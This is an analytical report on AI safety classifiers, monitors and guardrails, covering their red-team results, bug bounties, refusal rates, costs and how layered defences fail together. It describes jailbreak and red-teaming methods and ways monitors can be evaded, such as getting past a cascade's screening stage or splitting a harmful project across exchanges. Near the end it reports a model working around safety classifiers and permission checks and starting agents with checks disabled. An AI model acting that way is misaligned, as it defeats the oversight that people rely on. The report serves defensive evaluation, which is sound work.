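In the paper, the prototype did well against human red teamers but was too strict and expensive to sell. The deployable version was less strict and had low running costs, but no human red teamer attacked it. Anthropic's later post, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, does not separate the two systems, and lists the automated results, the outcome of a human test and the costs together as facts about "the first generation".

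In an intermediate version, the team applied the improved method to the prototype's broader subject and got a refusal rate of about 1.74% on Claude.ai traffic. This version also did better than the prototype on the replayed prompts, but nobody had written those prompts to attack it.

### How strong was the automated test?

The 5,681 attempts combined disguises that the team had kept out of the training data. Some disguises were new, and some were aimed specifically at classifiers. The team first removed any prompt that failed to get a harmful answer from a helpful-only model, so every remaining attempt could have worked on an undefended system.

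The test also required less of the attacker than the human test had. An answer counted as harmful if it covered at least two points and about a quarter of those in a typical unguarded answer, and if a language model rated it as answering the question. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the post that accompanied the paper, reports an attack success rate of 86% without classifiers and 4.4% with them. No single disguise worked on all ten questions.

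But these attacks were static. As with the model tuned on WildJailbreak, good results against them may not carry over to adaptive attacks. A filter that stops 95% of fixed attempts could fail against someone who keeps adjusting the 5% that get through.

Anthropic also compared its classifiers with the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to do the same job without special training. The team tried plain instructions, written reasoning before the verdict, and 32 worked examples in the prompt. On this fixed, well-defined subject, the smaller trained classifiers caught more attacks than any of these prompted versions, wrongly refused fewer requests and cost less to run.

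### Who pays for the false positives

The increase of 0.38 percentage points comes from 5,000 conversations on Claude.ai, so it represents about 19 extra refusals. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant, but the classifiers may still cause extra refusals, because the sample was too small to measure the rate precisely. At the measured rate, there would be 3,800 extra refusals in a million conversations, presumably nearly all in response to harmless requests.

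False positives mostly affect people who ask about chemistry. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, a public log of real chatbot use, the classifiers blocked 3.4% that Claude would have answered, about nine times the rate on general traffic. The false positive rate was 1.5% on an exam-style set of chemistry questions, but 26% on much harder, graduate-level questions.

So the system works worst for experts, who are the most likely to have a good reason to ask. At the same attack detection rate, larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes, which suggests that the smaller ones didn't interpret the questions accurately enough.

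The 23.7% overhead is an estimate based on Anthropic's model prices, not a measurement on running hardware. The average conversation in the sample had about 19,300 input tokens and 600 output tokens. Both classifiers use models of the same size, so the input classifier accounts for about 97% of the added cost. An application with short prompts and long answers could have quite a different overhead.

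### Data, augmentation and size

Sharma and colleagues also varied one ingredient at a time, and compared how many jailbreaks each classifier caught at a fixed false positive rate.

More training data helped substantially, and a wider range of rewordings, translations and disguises generally helped too. Larger classifiers caught more attacks, and larger input classifiers also had a smaller gap between familiar attacks and held-out ones. The team tested five model sizes with the same data and training settings, so the differences between them should mostly reflect size.

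More training data helps only if it is good. Low-quality attacks from automated red teaming made the classifiers worse, and Markov and colleagues at OpenAI had seen the same effect with unchecked synthetic text.

Classifiers also did better when they were built from a model trained only to predict text than from a safety-tuned version. Safety tuning trains a model to treat certain content as harmful, which can conflict with the constitution. For example, a safety-tuned model may treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, when the classifier should flag only content about chemical weapons.

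Oddly, output classifiers did better on the held-out attacks than on familiar ones. Sharma and colleagues suggest that the attacks' disguises were new only to the input classifier, since the output classifier never reads the prompt. Many of the held-out attacks also made Claude write strange, poor answers, which may have been easier to spot.

### The public demonstration

From 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could visit Anthropic's website and try to get a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chat interactions and about 3,700 hours of effort.

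Four participants got through all eight questions, all in the last two of the seven days. Anthropic judged one of their methods a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, because the second needed parts of the answer in the prompt and substantial changes between questions. It paid the four winners $55,000 in total.

According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each winner needed at least an estimated 33 hours to break the system, and the average was 50. Even after answering seven questions, participants needed at least three more hours for the eighth, so their methods did not automatically work on the next question.

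Anthropic adds that the successful answers contained less detail than an unguarded model's. The checklist scores support this on seven of the eight questions, but on the second question the jailbroken answers scored slightly higher, 4.8 against 4.4. The scores may understate what the jailbreaks could do, because participants moved on as soon as an answer passed.

The demonstration made some things easier for attackers than they would be in practice. Participants learned from an automated grader whether each answer was good enough, while a real attacker could find out only by trying the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could normally patch a weakness or investigate a user who kept triggering them. The grader had faults and refused to grade about 1% of submissions, but Anthropic found that correcting them would have changed only 0.26% of results.

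Participants found one universal jailbreak in the demonstration and none in the first test. The two used different classifiers, questions and people, so comparing these results can't show how much robustness Anthropic gave up to reduce refusals.

### The classifiers in service

Anthropic first used the method to protect a released model in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. The classifiers initially covered only biological weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a constitution with an additional middle category for uses that could be legitimate but are also relevant to the threat. Organisations that pass a check can receive exemptions, which should help some of the experts the filter would otherwise obstruct.

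Synthetic data also helps Anthropic repair the classifiers. When someone finds a new jailbreak, a language model can write many variations of it, and the team can train a classifier on them. Anthropic reports that this training greatly reduces the success of similar attacks but helps less against different ones.

Anthropic deployed smaller classifiers than those in the demonstration and aimed for a lower false positive rate. It warned that these classifiers might therefore be less robust than the public results implied. Before the release, it invited people to attack an updated version on Claude 3.7 Sonnet for rewards of up to $25,000, according to its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025).

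*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a large human test of a system with a low refusal rate, which the first paper lacked. The team at Anthropic guarded Claude 3.7 Sonnet with separate input and output classifiers and set their thresholds to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations. In 695,000 queries, red teamers found 13 serious vulnerabilities, each of which got the model to answer more than five of eight questions at half the detail of an unguarded model. Four of the 13 got it to answer all eight, and these took an average of 27 hours of work by the participants' own account.

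A practical version of the system could therefore delay a skilled attacker for days, but not indefinitely. Some of the successful attacks relied on answers that looked harmless without the prompt, so the 2026 successor judges each answer together with the conversation that led to it.

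## Two-stage safeguards in production at Anthropic and OpenAI

The Anthropic system that Cunningham and colleagues described in January 2026 reads messages and answers together, because separate filters can miss harm that is visible only in the whole exchange. It uses far less compute than Anthropic's 2025 classifiers. OpenAI had deployed a two-stage safeguard for biology in July 2025. Both companies run a lightweight check on all traffic to decide which cases need a more compute-intensive one.

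### One classifier for the whole exchange

An *exchange classifier* first scores the user's message alone. Then, after each batch of tokens Claude writes, the classifier scores the message together with the answer so far. The system stores its computations on the message, so it doesn't have to reprocess the message for every batch.

The team built the exchange classifier without a new training method, by running an ordinary input classifier, built from Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the answers as well. This used about 50% more compute than the old pair of filters, because a smaller model had previously checked the answers. They tested the exchange classifier without the old output classifier, though they could have kept it as an extra layer.

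Some of the attacks that beat the old filters also made Claude's answers worse. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one such attack and 49% under another. Cunningham and colleagues find this only partly reassuring, because the gap between the two results suggests that attackers could find disguises that do less damage to the answers.

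### The cascade and its cost

To reduce computation, the team built a cascade. A small screening classifier reads every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a main classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The screening classifier can't refuse anything, so a false alarm uses some extra computation but doesn't affect the user. The team could therefore set the screening threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from internal red teaming.

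The screening classifier costs about a third as much to run as the main classifier, and it escalates about 10% of traffic. If running the main classifier on everything costs 1, the cascade costs

1/3 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43.

The screening classifier accounts for 77% of that total, so using a more efficient one is the obvious way to save more. Halving its contribution would reduce the total to 0.27, while halving the share of escalated traffic would reduce it only to 0.38.

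Cunningham and colleagues report that the cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the exchange classifier. Much of that saving came from newer models and more efficient software, because the updated main classifier alone already used three times less compute. The cascade itself therefore reduced compute by a factor of about 1.8. The arithmetic above gives 2.3, but its inputs of one-third and 10% are approximate.

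A cascade also gives attackers a new target, the screening classifier. An attack that gets past it never reaches the main classifier.

### A probe inside the guarded model

As a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that reads these numbers. The guarded model has to compute them anyway, so the probe only needs to multiply each one by a learned weight and add up the results:

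z(t) = W · a(t) + b

p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z(t)))

Here a(t) is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The raw score z(t) is called a *logit*. The second formula turns it into p(t), the estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. Anthropic's probe uses the activations from every layer, and versions that used fewer layers missed more attacks.

A single token can produce a high score by accident, so the team trained the probe on an average over the last M tokens:

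z̄(t) = [z(t) + z(t−1) + … + z(t−M+1)] / M

Anthropic set the window size, M, to 16 tokens. With a window of four, suppose a harmless sentence produces the logits −3, −2, 5 and −4. The third token alone would give a 99% probability of harm, but the average logit is −1, which gives 27%. A harmful passage with logits of 1, 3, 5 and 3 averages 3, which gives 95%.

At run time, the system instead uses an exponential moving average, which mixes each new logit into the previous average. It therefore stores only one number between tokens rather than the last 16 logits.

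As in 2025, each training label applies to the whole text, so ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on an innocent sentence that could open either a harmful answer or a harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each position a weight that depends on the probe's own score:

w(t) = e^(z̄(t)/τ) / Σ e^(z̄(s)/τ)

loss = Σ w(t) × BCE(y, p̄(t))

The first sum runs over every position s from the first full window onwards, and the second covers the same positions. As in the 2025 loss, y is the label and BCE is the binary cross-entropy, while p̄(t) is the probability corresponding to z̄(t). The constant τ determines how strongly the highest scores dominate, and Anthropic set it to 1.

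Suppose an answer has only two positions, an opening with a smoothed logit of −4 and a later passage with a smoothed logit of 4. If the exchange is harmful, the opening has a loss of 4.02 because the probe rated it as harmless. But its weight is only about 0.0003, so training adds almost no penalty when the probe correctly rates an innocent opening as harmless. If the exchange is harmless, the later passage is a false alarm with the same loss of 4.02 and nearly all the weight, so training penalises a confident false alarm heavily.

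In the team's comparison, this loss worked better than the running maximum that Anthropic used in 2025. Smoothing and weighting each helped separately, and combining them helped most.

The probe itself adds negligible computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

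The team tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from human red teamers, and trained no classifier on any of those participants' exchanges. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat conversations, about 1.4% of the attacks succeeded. The probe did better than the cascade's screening classifier and almost as well as its main classifier. But it flagged more harmless scientific requests than the main classifier did, so it would be a poor choice to make the final decision alone. The attacks were also static, because the red teamers had written them against other systems.

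### Combining the probe with a classifier

Averaging the probe's logit with the main classifier's stopped more attacks than either did alone. It also worked better than averaging the main classifier with the screening classifier. The two external classifiers tend to rank attacks similarly, and the probe's scores agree with theirs less often. The team chose the best weights using the test data, which inflates the combination's results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

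In the final system, a probe on Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores every exchange as Claude writes. If the score stays below a threshold, the answer continues. If it rises above the threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

The probe escalated about 5.5% of production traffic. Since the probe uses almost no compute, the system should need about 5.5% of the compute required to run the classifier on all traffic, compared with 43% for the earlier cascade. This roughly eightfold reduction matches the one Cunningham and colleagues report. They also report a more than 40-fold reduction compared with the original exchange classifier.

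### Few findings behind the comparison

Anthropic had participants in its bounty programme attack each system, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. A *high-risk finding* is an attack that meets the standard already described for the old filters, with more than five of the eight questions answered. Some systems received far more attacks than others, so Cunningham and colleagues compare findings per query:

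| System | High-risk findings | Queries | Findings per million queries | 95% interval (author's arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

Each interval gives the range of true rates that fit the count reasonably well, assuming the findings are independent random events with a constant rate (a Poisson distribution). The intervals are not Anthropic's.

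The exchange classifier appears to have halved the rate, but that comparison depends on only two findings. If it were no better than the separate filters, a split at least this favourable to it would occur about 25% of the time. The evidence is stronger for the three newer systems combined, which had eight findings in 993,000 queries. Chance alone would produce a result that good only 4–5% of the time.

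The counts are too low to rank the newer systems. At the cascade's rate, 198,000 queries would produce 1.7 findings on average, so the final system's single finding is about what one would expect if it were no better than the cascade.

The intervals understate the uncertainty. One skilled participant can send thousands of queries and account for several findings, so the events aren't independent. Anthropic also changed the programme before testing the cascade. It replaced four of the eight questions, gave participants the old questions and their grading checklists, and raised the rewards for universal jailbreaks. Participants no longer used up credits with each query, so they may have sent more queries per idea, which would lower the rate without making the system safer. The guarded model also changed, from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4 and then Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the team expects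 the classifiers to matter more than the model.

The hours per finding didn't improve steadily either. The exchange classifier's only universal jailbreak took 100 hours to find, compared with an average of 27 for those against the old system. The cascade's five high-risk findings took 33 hours on average, and the final system's took 30.

No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak for the cascade, but expert red teamers outside the programme did. Cunningham and colleagues report in a footnote that this took substantial effort and automated tools. A bounty programme can therefore miss weaknesses that better-equipped attackers would find.

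Participants spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. The paper doesn't say whether the experts who broke the cascade also attacked this version. People outside Anthropic carried out the attacks, but the company chose the questions, graded the answers automatically and counted the findings.

The team recommends regularly testing the complete system with human testers as well as synthetic attacks, because software faults can let attacks through, as they did in the 2025 test.

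### Refusals and running costs

Anthropic measured the final system's refusal rate between 1 December 2025 and 1 January 2026 in a *shadow deployment*, in which a system scores live traffic without acting on the results. Cunningham and colleagues give these figures for the four systems:

| System | Computation, relative to separate filters | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 100% | 0.073% |
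| Exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system needs by far the least compute, but it refuses slightly more queries than the earlier cascade. Its refusal rate of 0.05% would mean 500 refusals per million queries. Anthropic describes this as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused, so the 500 could include some real attacks. The number of harmless queries refused is probably a little lower.

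Anthropic also describes the result as an 87% drop from the first generation, comparing 0.05% with the 0.38 percentage points of extra refusals in the small 2025 sample. The drop is about 32% compared with Anthropic's later version of the separate filters, which refused 0.073%.

The saving in computation is much clearer. Anthropic estimates that the final system would add about 1% to the computation needed for Claude Opus 4's traffic, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 classifiers. The figures for computation and refusals both come from Anthropic itself.

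### OpenAI's biology monitor

OpenAI introduced its two-stage monitor with ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that can browse the web and carry out tasks. OpenAI describes the monitor in the agent's system card, a document that reports a model's tests and safeguards. The company had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied its safeguards for high-risk models as a precaution.

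The first tier is a fast classifier that checks only whether content is about biology. If it is, the second tier, a reasoning model, assigns the response to a category of OpenAI's biological risk taxonomy, if any applies. The main categories are help with weapons, high-risk dual-use research, and general scientific explanation. The monitor checks user messages, external tool calls and final answers in all of the agent's traffic.

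Suppose a student asks how vaccines train the immune system. The topic classifier should flag the question as biology, and the reasoning monitor should classify the answer as a general explanation and let the student see it. A question about train times should never reach the reasoning monitor.

OpenAI tested the two tiers separately. Recall is the share of relevant cases that a classifier catches:

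| | Topic classifier | Reasoning monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Separate biology from other subjects | Separate dangerous biology from other biology |
| Test data | Content resembling normal traffic, with synthetic labels | Difficult cases labelled by biology experts |
| Recall | 96.0% | 83.8% |
| Precision | 73.7% | 64.7% |

The topic classifier's low precision does little harm because its false positives only send unrelated conversations to the reasoning monitor, but a false positive from the reasoning monitor can block a legitimate answer. About 35% of the reasoning monitor's flags in this test were wrong, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tolerated some wrongly blocked requests in exchange for higher recall.

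The test set included both jailbreaks that an earlier version of the monitor had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk research, so ordinary biology questions should cause fewer errors. Multiplying the two recall figures gives about 80%, but this isn't a reliable estimate of the whole monitor's recall because OpenAI measured them on different data.

The model's own safety tuning is a separate layer. Without the monitor, the agent responded safely 87.9% of the time on difficult prompts written by red teamers with doctorates relevant to biosafety, and 96.9% of the time on selected prompts resembling risky production traffic. The monitor must catch the remaining cases, which are presumably among the hardest to recognise.

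Cunningham and colleagues contrast OpenAI's topic classifier with their own first stage, which looks for jailbreak attempts. Recognising a subject is easier than recognising a bad purpose, and the topic classifier doesn't depend on recognising new jailbreaks. But it sends every biologist's work to the slower monitor, and it would miss an exchange whose biological subject was well hidden.

### Outside tests of ChatGPT agent

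OpenAI had 16 people with relevant doctorates attack an early version of the complete system. They submitted 110 sets of conversations that they considered unsafe and 69 that they considered safe but worth reviewing. Twenty-five of the 69 were examples of over-refusal. Of all 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. Before release, OpenAI either fixed the problem or decided on review that its policy allowed the content.

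FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, tested ChatGPT agent for 40 hours and found three partial vulnerabilities, each of which got past some layers of the safeguards but not all. It warned that the safeguards relied heavily on monitoring the agent's reasoning and tool use, and that this monitoring could become a single point of failure. FAR.AI still considered the agent more resistant to biological jailbreaks than the other models it had tested in a comparable way.

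The UK government's AI Security Institute found more serious weaknesses. It had access to the monitor's reasoning and the text of its policy, which an ordinary attacker would not have. Over four rounds of attacks and repairs, starting with OpenAI's earlier o3 model, it identified seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of ChatGPT agent.

OpenAI reports that it fixed all seven weaknesses, but when it published the system card, it still planned to give the institute the updated system for further testing. Outside testers had therefore confirmed the weaknesses but not that the fixes worked. The successive rounds suggest that one round of testing and repair would not have been enough.

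A further study tested whether ChatGPT agent made dangerous tasks easier for people without a background in biology. Participants took two one-hour quizzes on producing biological agents, one with ChatGPT agent and one with search engines and other ordinary resources. On one subject, the average score was 50.5% with ChatGPT agent and 44.7% without it. On the other, it was 36.9% with ChatGPT agent and 37.8% without it. OpenAI designed the study to detect only a large effect, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

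### Account bans

OpenAI also scans conversations for signs that someone is trying to create a biological threat. Automated systems and human reviewers, including experts on biological threats, decide whether to ban the account. The company tries to stop banned users from returning under other names, and in extreme cases it may notify the police.

Banning accounts helps because OpenAI assumes that an attacker would need to probe the model persistently for weeks or months to cause severe harm. A filter that misses one request in ten will eventually let something through, but an attacker who loses an account after a few blocked requests gets fewer chances. The system can also act on a conversation that the filters failed to block.

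OpenAI tested the process with two days of red teamers' traffic. The system sent every active red teamer to human review, and the reviewers banned them all. This is encouraging, but people hired to attack a system repeatedly are easier to identify than someone who spreads a few careful requests over several accounts. The test also can't show how often OpenAI would ban a legitimate biologist.

Another gap in OpenAI's safeguards is that a user could briefly see forbidden information in a summary of the agent's reasoning or actions, even if the monitor blocks the final answer. OpenAI considers these summaries unlikely to contain enough detail to cause harm.

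### Cyber safeguards in the 2026 system cards

OpenAI took the same precaution with GPT-5, classifying its reasoning version, gpt-5-thinking, as highly capable in biology and chemistry. In that model's system card, the first tier of safeguards is the same kind of topic classifier. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), GPT-5.4 Thinking was the company's first general-purpose model with safeguards for high capability in cybersecurity. These safeguards build on the ones for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model.

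Anthropic has extended its two-stage design to cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, describes a probe that screens all traffic and a language model that evaluates whatever the probe flags. The final decision combines both results, as in the January system. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, from September, describes the same arrangement. In this version, the probe escalates anything that appears to concern cybersecurity, which makes it more like OpenAI's topic classifier.

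Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can use Fable 5.1, while Anthropic gives vetted people and organisations access to Mythos 5.1, which has fewer restrictions.

To train the cyber classifiers, Anthropic started with examples of forbidden exchanges and altered them to resemble the jailbreaks that concerned it most. It then repeatedly added attacks from automated red teaming. It gave extra weight to long agentic tasks because these could enable large-scale abuse.

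Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the maximum score on Anthropic's set of harmful cyber requests. A more demanding internal test uses a model without safety tuning as an adaptive attacker. The attacker can call the guarded model up to 400 times, learns when the safeguards block it, and can return to an earlier point and try something else. An automatic check then determines whether the attack achieved a concrete goal. Anthropic reports a very low success rate against Opus 5 and found Fable 5.1 about as robust as its predecessor, Fable 5.

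Anthropic also worked with three outside companies:

| Tester | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Trajectory Labs | About 100 hours; one task completed, no new universal jailbreak | About 74 hours; no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, no universal jailbreak |
| 10a Labs | About 16 hours and an automated attacker; no task completed | More than 6,700 prompts; no output that could serve as a weapon |
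| Gray Swan | Automated attacker, 150 attempts per task; no task completed | Automated attacker; no working exploit, useful answers to 2 of 200 queries |

These results are good, but the time spent was short compared with the 1,736 hours in the January test. The tasks also differed, so the totals aren't directly comparable.

Trajectory Labs obtained working exploits in four sessions by combining Fable 5.1's output with help from a less capable model. Anthropic says its policy allowed the individual requests to Fable 5.1 and that the other model supplied the critical steps. It expects weaker models could produce similar results without Fable 5.1, but doesn't report testing this. Even an accurate exchange classifier can miss a harmful project if no single exchange reveals the project's purpose.

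The classifiers may also have to stop the model they guard from getting around them. While monitoring internal use, Anthropic found rare cases in which Mythos 5.1 worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks, apparently to finish a user's task. Anthropic reports that these cases, together with very rare ones in which the model started other agents with permission checks disabled, made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions.

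### Wrongly blocked requests and fallback

The outside companies tested robustness but did not measure how often the safeguards block legitimate work. Anthropic measured that itself, using samples of real traffic that a language model had classified as defensive. The safeguards on Opus 5 blocked far fewer defensive coding tasks than those on Fable 5, and Fable 5.1 fell between them. Anthropic says it kept a wider safety margin for Fable 5.1 because the model is more capable of cyberattacks.

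Part of the improvement came from a policy change. Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 now let anyone search source code for security weaknesses, a routine part of writing safe software. They still block the same search in compiled programs, because attackers are more likely to work without the source code. Some defenders also need to inspect compiled programs, and Anthropic offers exemptions to vetted users.

The same system cards report that the models themselves rarely refuse harmless requests. In Anthropic's test of harmless requests on sensitive subjects, Fable 5.1 refused none through the developer interface and 0.34% on Claude.ai, where a system prompt adds safety instructions. Those instructions also raised the share of safe responses to harmful requests from 94.67% to 99.53%. But Anthropic ran these tests without the probes and classifiers, so the low refusal rates don't include harmless requests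 that the classifiers would block.

On most interfaces, a request that triggers Fable 5.1's cyber classifiers goes to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, instead of being refused. This *fallback* makes false positives less disruptive, since the user still gets an answer. Anthropic also changed a Fable 5 safeguard covering the development of advanced language models so that it now triggers a fallback to an Opus model.

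Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked because refining the filters first would have delayed the release by weeks or months. Fallback made it easier to release the model with such broad filters. Anthropic later rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, consulted experts, and retrained the classifier on new data.

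In Anthropic's own tests, the new classifier reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users should now get Fable 5's help more often with questions about symptoms, laboratory results and schoolwork. The 85% figure covers all fallbacks, justified or not, so it doesn't show what share of the remaining ones are mistakes.

Falling back to another model is less useful to someone who needs the stronger one. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5 isn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, because requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. The company has a separate programme for vetted life scientists, and OpenAI planned similar access to ChatGPT agent.

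Fallback also limits what an attacker can gain after triggering a classifier. In Anthropic's tests of cyber ability, the classifiers fired consistently, so Fable 5.1 performed almost exactly as well as Opus 4.8. A flagged attacker can still get any help the fallback model will provide, so that model needs its own safeguards.

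## Thirteen guardrails compared on the same attacks

Anthropic and OpenAI tested their safeguards with different questions, attackers and models, so we can't tell from their results which company's system is stronger. A fair comparison requires testing every guardrail against the same attacks, with the same model behind it. Wang and colleagues did this in 2025 with 13 guardrail configurations and nine attacks.

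Llama Guard, WildGuard and GuardReasoner each count twice, as input checks and as output checks. The others include Meta's PromptGuard and SelfDefend, a guardrail that members of the team developed. The attacks include jailbreaks written by real users, harmful requests in Bengali, and conversations spread over several messages. The main guarded model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The team repeated the tests on Vicuna-13B, an older open model with little safety tuning, and used two sets of harmless prompts to measure false positives. Wang and colleagues presented the peer-reviewed version at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in May 2026, but the figures below date from June 2025.

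| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Average attack success on Llama-3, no guardrail | 23.7% |
| Average attack success on Llama-3, best guardrail | 13.5% |
| Average attack success on Llama-3, SmoothLLM | 30.3% |
| Average attack success on Vicuna, no guardrail | 64.9% |
| Average attack success on Vicuna, SmoothLLM | 53.7% |
| Pass rate of Llama Guard's input check, real users' jailbreaks | 56.3% |

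| Highest false positive rate, harmless but alarming prompts | 22% |

The best guardrail prevented about 43% of the attacks that would have succeeded against Llama-3, but the choice of model made a larger difference. Without any guardrail, the average attack success rate was 41 percentage points lower on Llama-3 than on Vicuna. Adding the best guardrail to Llama-3 lowered it by another 10 points.

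SmoothLLM made Llama-3 less safe. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes some characters at random in each, has the model answer every copy, and follows the majority. Random changes can break an attack that depends on an exact string of characters, but they may also damage the wording that Llama-3 had learned to refuse. SmoothLLM helped Vicuna, which refused much less to begin with and so had fewer refusals to lose. A developer can't assume that a guardrail that improved one model will improve another.

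With most of the guardrails in place, one adaptive attack over several messages still succeeded more than 90% of the time. Each message in such an attack can look fairly innocent. If all nine attacks count equally, a 90% success rate on this one alone adds ten percentage points to a guardrail's average attack success rate. A hypothetical guardrail with an average of 15% could therefore stop about 94% of attempts in the other eight attacks but only 10% in this one.

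### Delay and wrongly blocked prompts

Input checks generally add less delay than output checks, because blocking a prompt saves the time the model would have spent answering it. The average added delay is roughly

input check: c − b × g

output check: d

where c and d are the times the two checks take, b is the share of prompts that the input check blocks, and g is the time the model needs for an answer. An output check has no such saving.

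Suppose an input check takes 0.1 seconds and an answer takes 3 seconds. In a test where the check blocks 40% of the prompts, it appears to save 1.1 seconds on average. In ordinary traffic, where it might block one prompt in 1,000, it adds almost the full 0.1 seconds. Delay measured on attacks is therefore a poor predictor of how long ordinary users will wait.

The worst guardrail blocked 22% of harmless prompts that sound alarming. That would matter a great deal to a security company or a poison helpline, but much less to a bank, whose customers rarely write such prompts.

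### Do the layers fail independently?

Developers who put a guardrail in front of a safety-tuned model may want to estimate how often an attack will get past both. The exact formula is

attack success rate = guardrail pass rate × share of passed attacks that the model then answers.

The last term is hard to know in advance. A common shortcut replaces it with the unguarded model's failure rate on all the attacks. This is correct only if the guardrail and the model fail independently, meaning that the guardrail is equally likely to miss attacks that would succeed against the model and attacks that the model would refuse.

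Wang and colleagues' results can be used to test this assumption. On the real users' jailbreaks, Llama-3 alone failed on 7.8%, and Llama Guard's input check let through 56.3%. If these failures were independent, the combined rate would be 0.563 × 0.078, or 4.4%, but the observed rate was 6.2%.

If Llama-3 gave similar answers in both runs, it failed on about 11% of the prompts that Llama Guard passed but would have failed on only 3.7% of those that Llama Guard blocked. So although Llama Guard blocked 44% of the prompts, it prevented only about 21% of the successful attacks, because Llama-3 would have refused many of the blocked prompts anyway.

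Other combinations gave different results:

| Guarded model and attacks | Predicted if independent | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3, real users' jailbreaks | 4.4% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3, one set of multi-turn attacks | 22% | 22% |
| Vicuna, real users' jailbreaks | 26.7% | 19.4% |

Vicuna and Llama Guard together stopped more attacks than they would have if their failures were independent. Vicuna probably complied with many openly harmful requests, which Llama Guard recognises most easily, so the guardrail blocked a disproportionate share of the attacks that would have worked. Llama-3 already refused most of those requests, so the attacks that succeeded against it were more likely to be well disguised, and a good disguise can also fool a guard model.

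This makes multiplication riskiest for well-defended systems, where the attacks that remain are hard for every layer. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy and 10% are hard. Two layers each miss 2% of the easy ones and 82% of the hard ones, so each misses 10% overall. Multiplying the overall rates predicts that 1% of attacks will beat both. Even if the layers fail independently within each group, the true rate is

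0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8%.

Nearly all the successful attacks are hard ones. A third layer with the same error rates would reduce the total only to 5.5%, although multiplying the overall rates would predict 0.1%. A developer would gain more from a layer that catches the hard attacks, even if it catches fewer attacks overall. Such a layer usually has to use information the other layers don't use, such as the model's answer or its internal activations.

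### The same test on household robots

The independence test can be repeated on different guardrails using a later benchmark. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared six guardrails for *embodied agents*, which control a robot or, as here, a simulated body. The agents worked in a simulated home, and GPT-4o or DeepSeek-V3.2 planned their actions. The researchers disguised 300 dangerous instructions with five attacks and used 300 safe household tasks to measure usability.

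The benchmark separates passing a guardrail from causing harm, much as the 2025 comparison separates pass rate from attack success. An attack passes if the guardrail never intervenes. It succeeds only if the harm happens in the simulator, such as the agent starting a fire. The simulator checks the final state of the objects for some tasks, and GPT-4o judges the record of actions for the rest.

The table applies the same multiplication as before to each of the five attacks, then averages the results. The observed rates come from Wang and colleagues, and the predictions are this report's own calculations from their figures. All the checks read only text.

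| Check | Predicted, GPT-4o | Observed, GPT-4o | Predicted, DeepSeek | Observed, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision on the instruction | 18.3% | 20.1% | 15.7% | 17.7% |
| EMBGuard on the instruction | 15.7% | 19.7% | 13.9% | 17.5% |
| MADRA on the instruction | 10.5% | 13.4% | 20.8% | 24.6% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision on the plan | 21.0% | 21.2% | 20.0% | 20.2% |
| EMBGuard on the plan | 17.9% | 19.6% | 16.6% | 18.2% |

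For the three checks on the instruction, multiplying the rates always underestimates the harm, by about a tenth to a fifth of the observed rate. When each attack is considered separately, harm was more frequent than it would be if the guardrail and planner failed independently in 29 of the 30 combinations of check, attack and planner, though sometimes only slightly. An instruction worded well enough to get past the guardrail evidently tends to work on the planner too.

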